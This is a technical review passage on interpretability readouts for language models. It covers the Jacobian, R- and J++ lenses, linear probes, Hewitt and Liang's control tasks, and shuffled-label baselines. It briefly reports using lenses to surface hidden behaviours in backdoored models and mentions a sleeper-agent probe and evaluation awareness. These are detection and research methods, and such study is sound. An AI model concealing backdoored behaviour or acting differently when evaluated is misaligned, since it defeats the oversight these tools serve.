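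The readout also depends on the layer at which effects are measured. Gurnee and colleagues' formula measures effects on the final layer, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they used the second-to-last. The model's last block seems to specialise in calibrating next-token predictions, and including it sometimes added noisy words to the readout. Leaving it out slightly improved the recovery of known concepts. Noisy words are false alarms, but they also push correct words down the list, so removing them can reduce misses too.

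The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians of the hidden states and applies the final normalisation afterwards. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that this is not the same as averaging the derivatives of the words' scores. Those derivatives include the effect of the normalisation, which varies with the context. It is unclear how much this difference alters the rankings.

Errors are much more visible in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues could make little sense of the noisy word lists from about the first third of the layers, where the lens's token directions also lie in a space of few dimensions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's score as the inner product of the hidden state with that token's direction, divided by a factor that is the same for all tokens. When more than a hundred thousand directions share a few dimensions, many of them must be similar, so a hidden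 state that raises one token's score will also raise the scores of many unrelated tokens. This may explain some of the noise, but it leaves open whether the model has formed no nameable concepts at these layers or the lens fails to find them.

The lens's last step, unembedding, scores only single tokens, so the lens listed "black" on a transcript about blackmail and "phot" where the hidden step was photosynthesis. Counting "black" as a hit for "blackmail" raises recall but creates a false alarm whenever the hidden state represents the colour. Neither the R-lens nor the J++ lens changes unembedding.

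Even with a perfect J, ranking by inner product would list related words together because their directions are similar. Gurnee and colleagues therefore sometimes search instead for a small set of token directions, typically no more than 25, whose weighted sum with nonnegative weights comes closest to the hidden state. Once "Mars" is in the set, "planet" adds little and tends to drop out.

This can lower recall, since the word that drops out may be the one a monitor is meant to detect. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared the two readouts. A concept's weight in the sparse sum had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with its place in the ordinary ranking, and was exactly zero in 90.9% of hidden states. Even with the same lens, a monitor that used the weights would often give different results from one that used the ranking.

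### Which concepts survive the average

An average need not resemble any of the things that went into it. If a direction raises a word in one text and lowers it equally in another, its average effect is zero, although it matters in both. Ostrow and colleagues worked out what determines whether a direction survives. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the averaged effect is a product of three factors:

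size of J · v = a(v) × ρτ(v) × ρc(v)

The magnitude a is the average size of the effect, ignoring which way it points. The lag coherence ρτ is between 0 and 1, and is high if the effect points the same way at every later position. The context coherence ρc is also between 0 and 1, and is high if the effect points the same way in different texts. Three directions with the same magnitude can then fare very differently:

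| Direction | Text 1: next token, token after | Text 2: next token, token after | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1 |
| **Alternates between positions** | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| **Depends on the text** | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | 0 |

The theory therefore predicts that the lens favours concepts with strong, lasting effects that are similar across texts. A document's topic is a good candidate, but word type is a poor one because it changes with every word. A concept is also hard to see if its effect depends on something else in the prompt. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of the rule "today is opposite day", which would change how the model has to process everything else.

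This means that recall depends on how long a concept persists. A lens could find nearly all the persistent topics in a test and still miss most of the concepts that a model uses for one step and then drops. The same preference might also cause false alarms. Because the lens amplifies steady directions, a faint trace of an earlier topic could outrank a stronger concept that the model is using only briefly.

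*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, as Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise it, finds that most of what the lens measures comes from effects on a few positions a short distance ahead. Despite the apparent conflict, the lens could still favour the directions whose effects fade least, even if effects in general fade quickly with distance.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the predictions on small models where they knew the hidden variables. They generated token sequences from three variables, each moving around a ring of states, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next token. In one experiment, the variables differed only in how long they tended to persist, and the lens ranked them by persistence, as predicted. In another, the variables moved around a ring of eight states at speeds of 0, 2 and 4. The lens ranked the slower variables higher in every training run at one layer and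 in all but one run at the other.

Results for context coherence were noisier. The order was again as predicted, but some of the lens's directions matched other features of the task instead of the three variables. The transformers had also learned to represent the most context-dependent variable more uniformly than the theory assumed. If large models do the same, the lens will miss fewer context-dependent concepts than the formula suggests.

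On four open language models, the lens's main directions, those that J amplifies most, were also more coherent than random ones. That check used only one dataset and one layer per model, and these directions are not the same as the directions for individual words. The theory explains which kinds of concept the lens is likely to find, but gives no error rate for any word.

### The R-lens

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* addresses the Jacobian lens's noise in the first third of the model. The R-lens's developers suspected that errors build up as the backward pass moves from the last layer to the first. Their lens keeps the Jacobian lens's formula but changes the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

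The three rules apply to three kinds of component. The final column shows what the R-lens uses in place of the true slope:

| Component | Example | True slope | R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normalisation** | (3, 4), rescaled to length 1, gives (0.6, 0.8) | 0 for a change along (3, 4) | 0.2 in every direction |
| **Activation function (SiLU)** | −2 gives −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| **Product of two inputs** | 3 × 4 gives 12 | 4 for the first input, 3 for the second | 2 for the first input, 1.5 for the second |

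Multiplying the R-lens's numbers by the inputs reproduces the output in every row. For the product, 2 × 3 + 1.5 × 4 = 12. The true slopes do not, since they give 24 for the product and zero for the normalisation. A lens multiplies its matrix by whole hidden states, so numbers that reproduce the whole output may suit it better than slopes that hold only for small changes.

However, the R-lens has a weaker causal interpretation. In the activation-function example, slightly increasing the input lowers the output, but the R-lens treats the increase as raising it. The R-lens no longer measures the effect of a small change, so whether its directions affect the model's computation has to be tested separately.

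The developers tested recall on five kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, misspelled words and rhyming couplets. At each layer, they checked whether the known concept was among the top ten tokens, and they averaged the results over layers. The R-lens had higher recall than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest in each of two architectures. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

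A score averaged over layers depends on how early a lens finds a concept, as well as whether it finds it. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. If the word then stayed in the list through layer 40, the R-lens would score about 98% and the Jacobian lens about 68%, although both found it. The R-lens's developers say that most concepts appear in later layers anyway, so the R-lens is more useful for tracking a computation through the model than for detecting whether a concept is there.

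It found some concepts that the Jacobian lens missed. On the misspelling "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never listed the word there. On "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens had it below rank 1,000. So recall rises, though probably by less than the average over layers suggests.

The main evidence on false alarms is that the R-lens's lists for early layers contained far fewer "trash tokens", such as strings of asterisks, word fragments and unrelated Chinese words. This makes the lists much easier to read. However, the developers report no false-positive rate for plausible related words, which are more likely than trash tokens to mislead a reader.

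The early reading of "Japan" on "sushi" at layer 2 could be the first step of the answer, or an association that the model retrieves whenever it reads "sushi". A prompt that mentions sushi without needing its country of origin would help distinguish these possibilities. In a prompt that only briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, the R-lens listed "physicists", which counts as a hit if the test is whether the concept is present, but perhaps not if the test is whether the model uses it.

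The developers did run an intervention, on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's direction. This supports the claim that the R-lens finds directions the models use. But they removed the directions at the second-to-last token of the prompt, so the test doesn't show that the models were already using "Japan" at the word "sushi".

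They also trained probes to tell apart ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten athletes, and took the first layer where accuracy reached 99% as a rough limit on how early a lens could find them. The R-lens came much closer to this limit than the Jacobian lens did. For landmarks, it even listed the concept before the layer where the probes reached 99%. Perhaps the threshold was too strict, or some of the earliest readings were correct by chance.

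### The J++ lens

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced in October 2026, deals with the noisy positions. It first sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters of similar ones and averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster. It then combines these averages with learned weights:

J++ = w₁ · J₁ + w₂ · J₂ + … + w₈ · J₈

Petrowitsch and colleagues report using eight clusters. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that produce poor readouts. In the earlier example of nine positions with an effect of 1 and one with −20, a cluster containing only the outlier could get a weight of zero, which would restore the average to 1. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious tokens at the end.

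Learning the weights requires labelled examples, which the earlier lenses did not need. Each example is a task with a known intermediate step. For a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, that step is "heart", and the weights are fitted to make the lens list that word. Eight weights per layer are far too few to memorise a list of concepts, but they could still tune the lens to this kind of question. Good results on similar questions would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

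The labels mainly reward recall. They also penalise filler somewhat, because a token that ranks first for every question displaces the right answer on most of them. They penalise related words much less. A lens that ranks "heart" first and "lung" second does well on the heart question, and the task doesn't penalise it for "lung".

Discarding clusters could also remove true readings. If a concept has its usual effect mainly in computer code, and the code positions fall into a discarded cluster, the final matrix will translate that concept poorly. The lens also still has only one matrix per layer, so it can't translate the same direction differently in different contexts. A negative weight could stop two opposite effects from cancelling, but the lens would then get the sign wrong in one of the two contexts.

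Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that, across their evaluations, the J++ lens surfaced intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. Their short update gives no figures and is part of a series whose results are meant to be treated as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses on a different kind of task, using backdoored models. They applied each lens to the difference in weights and checked how highly it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. The J++ lens ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. It placed the word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. Results were mixed when they decoded differences in hidden states instead of weights.

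The J++ lens probably improved results partly by ranking fewer unrelated words highly. The plain Jacobian lens improved the target word's median rank across layers in 10 of the 12 settings, but it rarely improved the word's rank after the layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++ lens did improve the combined rank, which suggests that it suppresses some of those words. The comparison can't show whether the clusters, the changed backward pass or the token filter caused the improvement.

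The filter is the part most likely to lower recall along with false alarms. Suppose the word "error" appears in 30 of 100 readouts where nothing is wrong, and in 90 of 100 where the model has noticed a bug. Deleting the word lowers its false-positive rate from 30% to zero, but also lowers its recall from 90% to zero. The word was informative, since it was three times as likely to appear when the model had noticed a bug. Deleting a token is harmless only if it appears equally often whether or not its concept is present.

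A gentler option than deleting a word is to compare its score with a baseline. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, do something similar to measure a model's uncertainty. They take the Jacobian lens's directions for words of doubt and subtract those for words of certainty, which suppresses whatever the two groups share. For "error", a monitor could check whether the word ranks higher than it usually does on ordinary text. If a filter deletes tokens instead, users need a list of them. Without it, they can't tell whether the lens didn't find a missing word or the filter removed it.

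## Learned probes and shuffled-label baselines

The J++ lens learns eight weights per layer from labelled examples, while a linear probe learns one for every entry of the hidden state, or 4,096 for a model such as LLaMA 3.1 8B. The probe can therefore detect almost any property that can be labelled, including properties that no word names. It can also do well for the wrong reasons, for example by memorising its training examples.

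Researchers often check a probe's results by training it again on random labels. Giving each word the same random label every time it appears tests how much the probe can memorise, while shuffling labels across examples mostly tests for mistakes in the experiment.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to make p high for examples labelled yes and low for those labelled no. The usual loss is −log p for a yes and −log(1 − p) for a no, averaged over the examples.

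Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same questions under two instructions, one to reason step by step and one to answer at once. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning into the run that had to answer at once. They labelled the hidden state "recovering" if that run now gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained probes to predict this label from the hidden state alone. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

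Hidden states from the same piece of reasoning resemble one another, so Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the data by question to keep similar states from appearing in both the training and test sets. They trained on four fifths of the questions, tested on the rest, and rotated until they had tested every question. They also penalized large weights to discourage the probe from relying on quirks of its training set, and chose the strength of the penalty using only training questions. Only 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering, so they trained on equal numbers of recovering and non-recovering states but tested on the natural mix.

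### What a probe can find that a lens cannot

A lens has one direction per token at each layer, while a probe can use any direction. No token means "a state that gives the right answer when copied into another run", so a lens cannot list that property.

A probe can also learn to cancel noise. Suppose the second entry of a hidden state is noise that varies from prompt to prompt, and the first entry is the same noise plus 1 if a concept is present. With noise of 3, a state without the concept is (3, 3). With no noise, a state with the concept is (1, 0). A detector that uses only the first entry scores the state without the concept higher. A probe with w = (1, −1) subtracts the noise and scores the two states 0 and 1, respectively.

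The learned weights therefore need not point towards the concept. In the example, the concept lies along (1, 0) and the weights along (1, −1). Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the direction along which recovering and failed states differ. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. When they trained the probes on different questions, the weights also changed more than the difference between the class averages did. The sleeper-agent probe described earlier used such a difference of averages, which is more stable but cannot cancel noise.

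The probe form of a lens, which scores one chosen word, needs no training on labels. For the Jacobian lens, the vector w is Jᵀ·v, where v is the word's row of the unembedding matrix. *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied this probe to a model that takes sound as input. It measured the cosine between each recording's transported hidden state and the vector for "dog", then computed the AUROC for separating recordings with dogs from those without. It had estimated the lens on 1,000 text prompts and did not refit it for audio. It also tried "dog" plus "bark" minus "sound" minus "noise" with equal weights, so this also needed no training on labels.

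A lens vector chosen in advance cannot memorise the labels, because it isn't trained on them. If it separates the two kinds of recording, the separation comes from the model's own direction for the word. A poor score is harder to interpret, since the information may lie in a direction that the word's vector misses. A trained probe is better at finding information, but a high score needs more checking because the probe may have memorised the labels.

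### Finding a property and finding its use

A model may not use the information a probe decodes, so researchers often remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and check whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that this often removes very little of the information. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In a transformer that tracked bracket nesting, the new probe matched the old one's 100% accuracy. In another type of model, which tracked whether a count was odd or even, accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

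A model can store the same information more than once. If a hidden state is (y, y), deleting the first entry breaks a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read y from the second. The model's performance may drop a lot or not at all, depending on which copy its later layers use, but the hidden state still contains y either way.

Jiang instead deleted directions one after another until new probes did little better than chance, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy on average, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Likewise, a small drop in the lenses' removal tests does not mean that the model ignores the concept.

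### Memorising and confounded labels

With 4,096 weights and 200 training prompts, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore meaningless, so researchers report accuracy on held-out prompts. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same words can appear in both sets. If "Mars" does, for example, a probe can recognise the word and repeat the label it learned for it.

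The labels may also correlate with something simpler than the property of interest. Jiang trained probes to tell which of two types of bracket was innermost at a given point in a sequence. The answer depends on the order of the brackets, but counting how many of each type had appeared gave the right answer 75% of the time, so a probe with 75% accuracy might be reading only the counts. Jiang built a second test set on which the counts gave the right answer exactly 50% of the time. On that set, a probe at the third of four layers scored 96% on transformers trained to predict the bracket type, and 54% on transformers trained to predict only the depth of nesting. The balanced test set controlled for the confound, which random labels could not have done because they are also unrelated to the counts.

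Memorising is a greater worry with more complex probes. A multilayer probe passes the hidden state through one or more layers of its own before predicting, so it can find properties that no single direction captures. It can also compute a property that the model never represented. Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works, and mention a scoring method by Voita and Titov that weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

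### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, directly measured how much probes memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. The probe assigned each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective".

The control task keeps the same text and the same 45 tags but assigns one random tag to every occurrence of a given word, regardless of context. "Run", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. The task draws the tags in their real proportions, so that guessing common ones would be about as accurate as before.

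ELMo's hidden states cannot contain an arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and remember the word's tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the others.

Control-task selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The restricted probes have far fewer internal dimensions than the default probes.

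| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| **One hidden layer** | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| **Two hidden layers** | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| **Linear, restricted** | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| **One hidden layer, restricted** | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| **Two hidden layers, restricted** | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

All six probes do about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with one hidden layer could learn arbitrary tags assigned to each word almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags might therefore come from memorising each word's usual tag, and we can't tell from the score alone. The hidden states may still encode parts of speech well, since low selectivity only weakens the evidence that they do.

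Restricting the probes barely reduced their performance on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, left the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe at 4.1.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging but is little evidence about grammar.

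Selectivity depends on how hard the control task is. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one multilayer probe had a selectivity of −0.7 because it did better on the control than on the real task. That control had only three possible rules per word, such as "always attach to the first word of the sentence". Selectivities are therefore only comparable between probes tested with the same control.

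### Shuffling labels from example to example

Short descriptions of the method, including the one by Barez and colleagues, often cover the random labelling of inputs but leave out the rule that each word keeps its label. That rule makes the method a test of memorising.

Suppose "bank" occurs 100 times, 80 of them in the training data. In Hewitt and Liang's control, all 100 occurrences have the same random tag, so a probe that learns the tag from the 80 training occurrences gets the other 20 right. If researchers instead shuffle tags over individual occurrences, each "bank" gets its own random tag. The 80 training tags then contain no information about the other 20, so even the most powerful probe would score at chance on them. Hewitt and Liang distinguished these two kinds of randomness.

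Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) miss this distinction in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. They trained a multilayer probe to tell from the hidden states of two country names whether the countries share a border. They cited Hewitt and Liang for their control but shuffled the labels across examples. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so the selectivities they reported, 0.30 to 0.37, are essentially the probe's accuracy minus one half. These figures show that the probe beat guessing, but a probe that had memorised facts about countries would have got the same results. A closer equivalent to the original control would put each country in a random group and label two countries as neighbours if they share a group, which a probe could learn by memorising each country's group.

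Shuffling labels from example to example can also detect leakage, where information about the test labels gets into training. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who reuse published models, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining when results look too good. AUROC should fall to about 0.5, and a much higher value suggests leakage or some other error. Suppose a researcher uses all the prompts to pick the 50 entries of the hidden state that best match the labels, and only then sets some prompts aside for testing. Repeating both steps on shuffled labels would still give an AUROC above 0.5, which would expose the mistake.

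A shuffled-label baseline does not expose every leak. If the same prompt appears in both training and test data, shuffling gives the two copies unrelated labels, so the leak inflates the real score but not the control score. Giving all copies of a prompt the same shuffled label would reveal the leak, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang's control reveals memorisation.

Retraining the model on the shuffled labels matters too. Some software saves time by keeping the trained model's predictions and shuffling only the labels it compares them with. *bioLeak* (2026) explains that this tests whether predictions and labels are associated, whatever the cause. In its simulations, one kind of leakage produced a score of 0.99 on data with no real signal. Those predictions do match the labels, so they would pass the quicker test.

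Shuffled labels can also be used to measure selection effects. With 50 prompts of each kind, a detector with no predictive ability has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If a researcher tests 25 unrelated layers and reports the best, the expected score rises to about 0.61. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels for probes that predict whether medical answers are correct. The average AUROC across all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case.

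With real labels, the same probes scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so they clearly detected something that predicts the labels. The paper's conclusion that they detected correctness rather than some spurious structure goes too far. If correct answers tended to be shorter, a probe could score 0.75 by detecting length, and shuffling the labels would also reduce that score to chance.

### Controls that keep the position

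Two papers from 2026 designed their shuffles around a specific confound, the position of a token in its sequence.

Jiang trained small models on three tasks that require tracking whether a count is odd or even, how deeply brackets are nested, or how three objects are ordered after a series of rearrangements. The correct label at each step forms a trajectory, such as nesting depths of 1, 2, 3, 2. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the whole trajectory of another, which preserves any pattern in the labels that can be predicted from position alone. Nesting depth has 11 possible values but must be low near the start, so guessing from position is correct 24.2% of the time, compared with 9.1% for guessing evenly among the values.

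| Task | Guessing from position | Probe on exchanged labels | Probe on real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd or even** | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | Nearly 100% |
| **Nesting depth** | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| **Rearrangements** | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% in transformers, near 100% in the other models |

The control probes learned nothing beyond position, so position explains very little of the real scores. The control could also have revealed a faulty split that put parts of one sequence in both the training and held-out sets, because neighbouring labels in an exchanged trajectory are still correlated. Jiang presents the control as a selectivity test like Hewitt and Liang's, but it does not measure the probe's capacity. The labels of a held-out sequence come from an unrelated one, so even a very large probe has nothing to memorise.

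Mehrafarin and Konstas used one control of each type. In their data, hidden states from early in the reasoning were recovering more often than later ones. A probe could therefore have estimated a state's rough position in the reasoning and predicted the success rate at that position.

Their origin control gives every state at the same position one fixed random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's control with positions in place of words: a probe can learn it by recognising the position and remembering its label. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but which question succeeds becomes random. Here is a small example with three questions, where R stands for recovering and F for failed:

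| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real labels** | R, R, F | R, F, F | F, F, F |
| **Origin control** | F, F, F | R, R, R | F, F, F |
| **Within-position control** | F, R, R | F, F, R | F, F, F |

The average AUROCs over the 25 tasks were:

| | LLaMA, layer 29 | Qwen, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Real labels** | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| **Origin control** | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| **Within-position control** | 0.552 | 0.532 |

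The within-position figure is the right comparison for the confound. For LLaMA, knowing the success rate at each position gives a score about 0.05 above chance, while the real probe scores 0.34 above chance. The origin control scores higher because its labels are all-or-nothing at each position, so recognising the position helps more than it does with graded success rates. Despite the averages, Qwen's probe failed on a task about judging causes, with an AUROC of only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

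The probes may have partly been detecting how easy a question is, and neither control rules this out. If most states from easy questions are recovering and most from hard ones are not, a probe that recognises easy questions would do well on the real labels. It would fail on the within-position control because that control randomises which questions succeed. Shuffling labels only among states from the same question would test for this, since each question would keep its success rate.

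The probes also performed above chance on tasks they had not been trained on, in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks for each model. They therefore probably did not rely only on the details of one task, although easy questions may look alike across tasks.

### The random-model baseline

The control task relies on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this assumption failed. They compared three ways of getting parts of speech out of GPT-2: a linear probe, a multilayer probe, and a method they call prompting, in which they trained vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag.

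They ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values:

| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Random model, real tags | Random model, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| **Multilayer probe** | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| **Linear probe** | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

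By Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, prompting is the worst of the three methods, scoring 19.8 compared with 24.4 for the multilayer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe. Its accuracy on random tags was 74.5% with the trained model but only 7.7% with the random model. If the 74.5% came from prompting's own ability to memorise, the two accuracies should have been similar. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Learning arbitrary tags requires identifying each word, which is much easier from the trained model's states.

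Li and colleagues prefer to compare real-task accuracy on the trained model with that on the random model. Since the random model has learned nothing about grammar, any accuracy a method achieves on it must come from the method itself or from word identity. The difference between the two models is largest for prompting, at 81 points, compared with 51 for the linear probe and 46 for the multilayer probe.

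A low score on the random model is hard to interpret. It might mean that prompting adds little, or that prompting needs a working model to do anything, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random model may hinder the training. The result also depends on which weights are random. Hewitt and Liang used an untrained network too, but kept ELMo's trained word vectors as its input. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, since the probe on the untrained network depended more on recognising words. This suggests that ELMo had learned more about parts of speech from context than the small difference in accuracy indicates.

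A control task estimates how well a probe could score by memorising from these particular hidden states, while a random model estimates how much of the score depends on what the model learned in training. A careful study would report both baselines and state which weights it reset for the random model. The shuffled-weights test described earlier applied the random-model idea to the tuned lens.

### Shuffled labels for a lens

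The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses aren't trained on concept labels, so they can't be retrained on shuffled ones. But people who evaluate a lens usually have labels for the prompts, such as "requires Mars" and "does not require Mars", and can see them while making choices about the evaluation. They may pick the layer and position where the word shows up best, adjust the list of words that count as a hit, and then set the threshold. Each of these choices can fit the labels by chance.

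The shuffle should therefore cover the whole series of choices:

1. Score every prompt under every combination of layer, position, word list and threshold under consideration.
2. Pick the combination that best separates the two kinds of prompt, and record how well it does.
3. Shuffle the labels over the prompts and pick the best combination again, from scratch.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and compare the real result with the shuffled ones.

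The shuffled-label baseline takes little computing because the lens's scores do not depend on the labels, so neither the model nor the lens has to run again. The J++ lens is an exception if its weights were fitted to the same labelled prompts, since they must then be refitted after each shuffle.

Picking the best of many combinations can greatly increase the probability of a high score by chance. With 25 layers, 4 positions and 3 word lists, there are 300 combinations to test. If there are 100 prompts of each kind and the best combination has an AUROC of 0.62, chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 600 tries for a single combination chosen in advance, but about 40% of the time for the best of 300 unrelated combinations. Real combinations overlap a great deal, so the true probability is somewhere between these two, and shuffling the labels gives that probability without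 a separate calculation of the overlap.

The choice of word list alone can make a considerable difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens on a hidden state just before the reply to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker. An existing word list gave a median AUROC of 0.531 over four benchmarks. A longer list, scored as a difference between two groups of words, gave 0.717. On one benchmark the two lists scored 0.542 and 0.777, and on another both were near chance. The longer list may well be better, but anyone who picks the higher-scoring list after seeing such results has to repeat that selection for every shuffle of the labels.

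Researchers can also make all the choices on one set of prompts and test on another. Because the choices are fixed before the test, shuffling only the test labels is enough for the baseline.

The result is a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if the labels had nothing to do with the readouts:

p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as high) / (1 + permutations)

The 1 added to both the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so p is never zero. If 30 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labelling, p is 31/1,000, or 0.031.

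A small p-value means the readouts differ between the two kinds of prompt. The word might still appear in the readouts for most prompts without the concept, or its appearance might depend on some other difference between the prompts, as in the earlier example of Mars questions and recipes. Checking for these problems requires comparisons with irrelevant words and matched prompts.

### Reporting a shuffle

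With 100 shuffles, p can be no smaller than 0.0099, and with 500, no smaller than about 0.002. The number of prompts also limits p. With three prompts of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect result has a p of 0.05.

Related examples should have their labels shuffled together, because they are not independent evidence. If 100 prompts come from 10 templates, and all prompts from a template have the same label, shuffling labels prompt by prompt makes the shuffled results vary too little, so the p-value is too small. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes how a model relates evidence to a causal question, permuted its four labels separately for each training scenario but applied the same permutation to every example within a scenario. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same type. They shuffled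 the type labels of 25 tasks rather than those of the 600 task pairs, because pairs that share a task are related.

| Study | What moved together | Shuffles | What each shuffle repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | All labels of one sequence | 10 | Training the probe |
| *Same Evidence, Different Target* | All examples of one scenario | 1,000 | Training the probe and, where the labels had guided it, choosing the penalty |
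| Mehrafarin and Konstas, transfer test | All pairs that involve one task | 100,000 | Comparing the averages, with the probes unchanged |

A shuffled-label baseline needs the spread of the shuffled scores as well as their average. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which trains probes on models of brain recordings, gives both. On the task of telling apart two kinds of dementia, one model's probe scored 0.687, against 0.498 ± 0.090 on shuffled labels (p ≈ 0.02). Another model's probe scored 0.670, against 0.517 ± 0.106 (p ≈ 0.10). The real scores are almost the same and both shuffled averages are close to 0.5, so without the spread a reader couldn't tell how much weaker the second result is.

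Whether a result is significant can depend on which steps are repeated in each shuffle. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) ran the same shuffles of a health dataset twice, once with the model's settings fixed and once choosing them again for each shuffle. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded rose from 0.676 to 0.715, so a real score of 0.70 would have passed the first test and failed the second. For probes on hidden states, *Excess Separability* (2026) gives a formula that selects the best layer again in every shuffle. Its own main test avoided the problem by fixing a single measure in advance.

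Researchers can report all of this in a sentence or two. For a lens, they might write that they shuffled the labels among 40 templates 999 times and chose the layer, position, word list and threshold again after each shuffle. They would add that the shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that four of them reached the real value of 0.66, giving p = 0.005.

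## Measuring recall with concepts known in advance

To measure recall, researchers need a list of concepts that a decoder ought to find. They get one by writing prompts that seem to need a particular hidden step. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of such prompts, and the Jacobian lens recovered more of the expected concepts than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all six. Their scores don't count the wrong words that a lens lists. Attempts to repeat the comparison on open models have had mixed results.

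### Misses that belong to the model

A model completing the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" is expected to work out "France" as a hidden step, but it could answer "Paris" without doing so. Nanda's commentary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Champagne might evoke a general idea of Frenchness, which the model combines directly with the idea of a capital city. A lens would then be right to leave out "France", but the test would still count the omission as a miss.

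A miss may also have a more ordinary explanation. The model may not have learned where champagne comes from, or it may represent "France" at a position other than the one the researchers read. It may also represent the concept by another word. One of the tests below checks for the English word "small" on a Spanish prompt, so it would record a miss for a model that did the same computation in Spanish.

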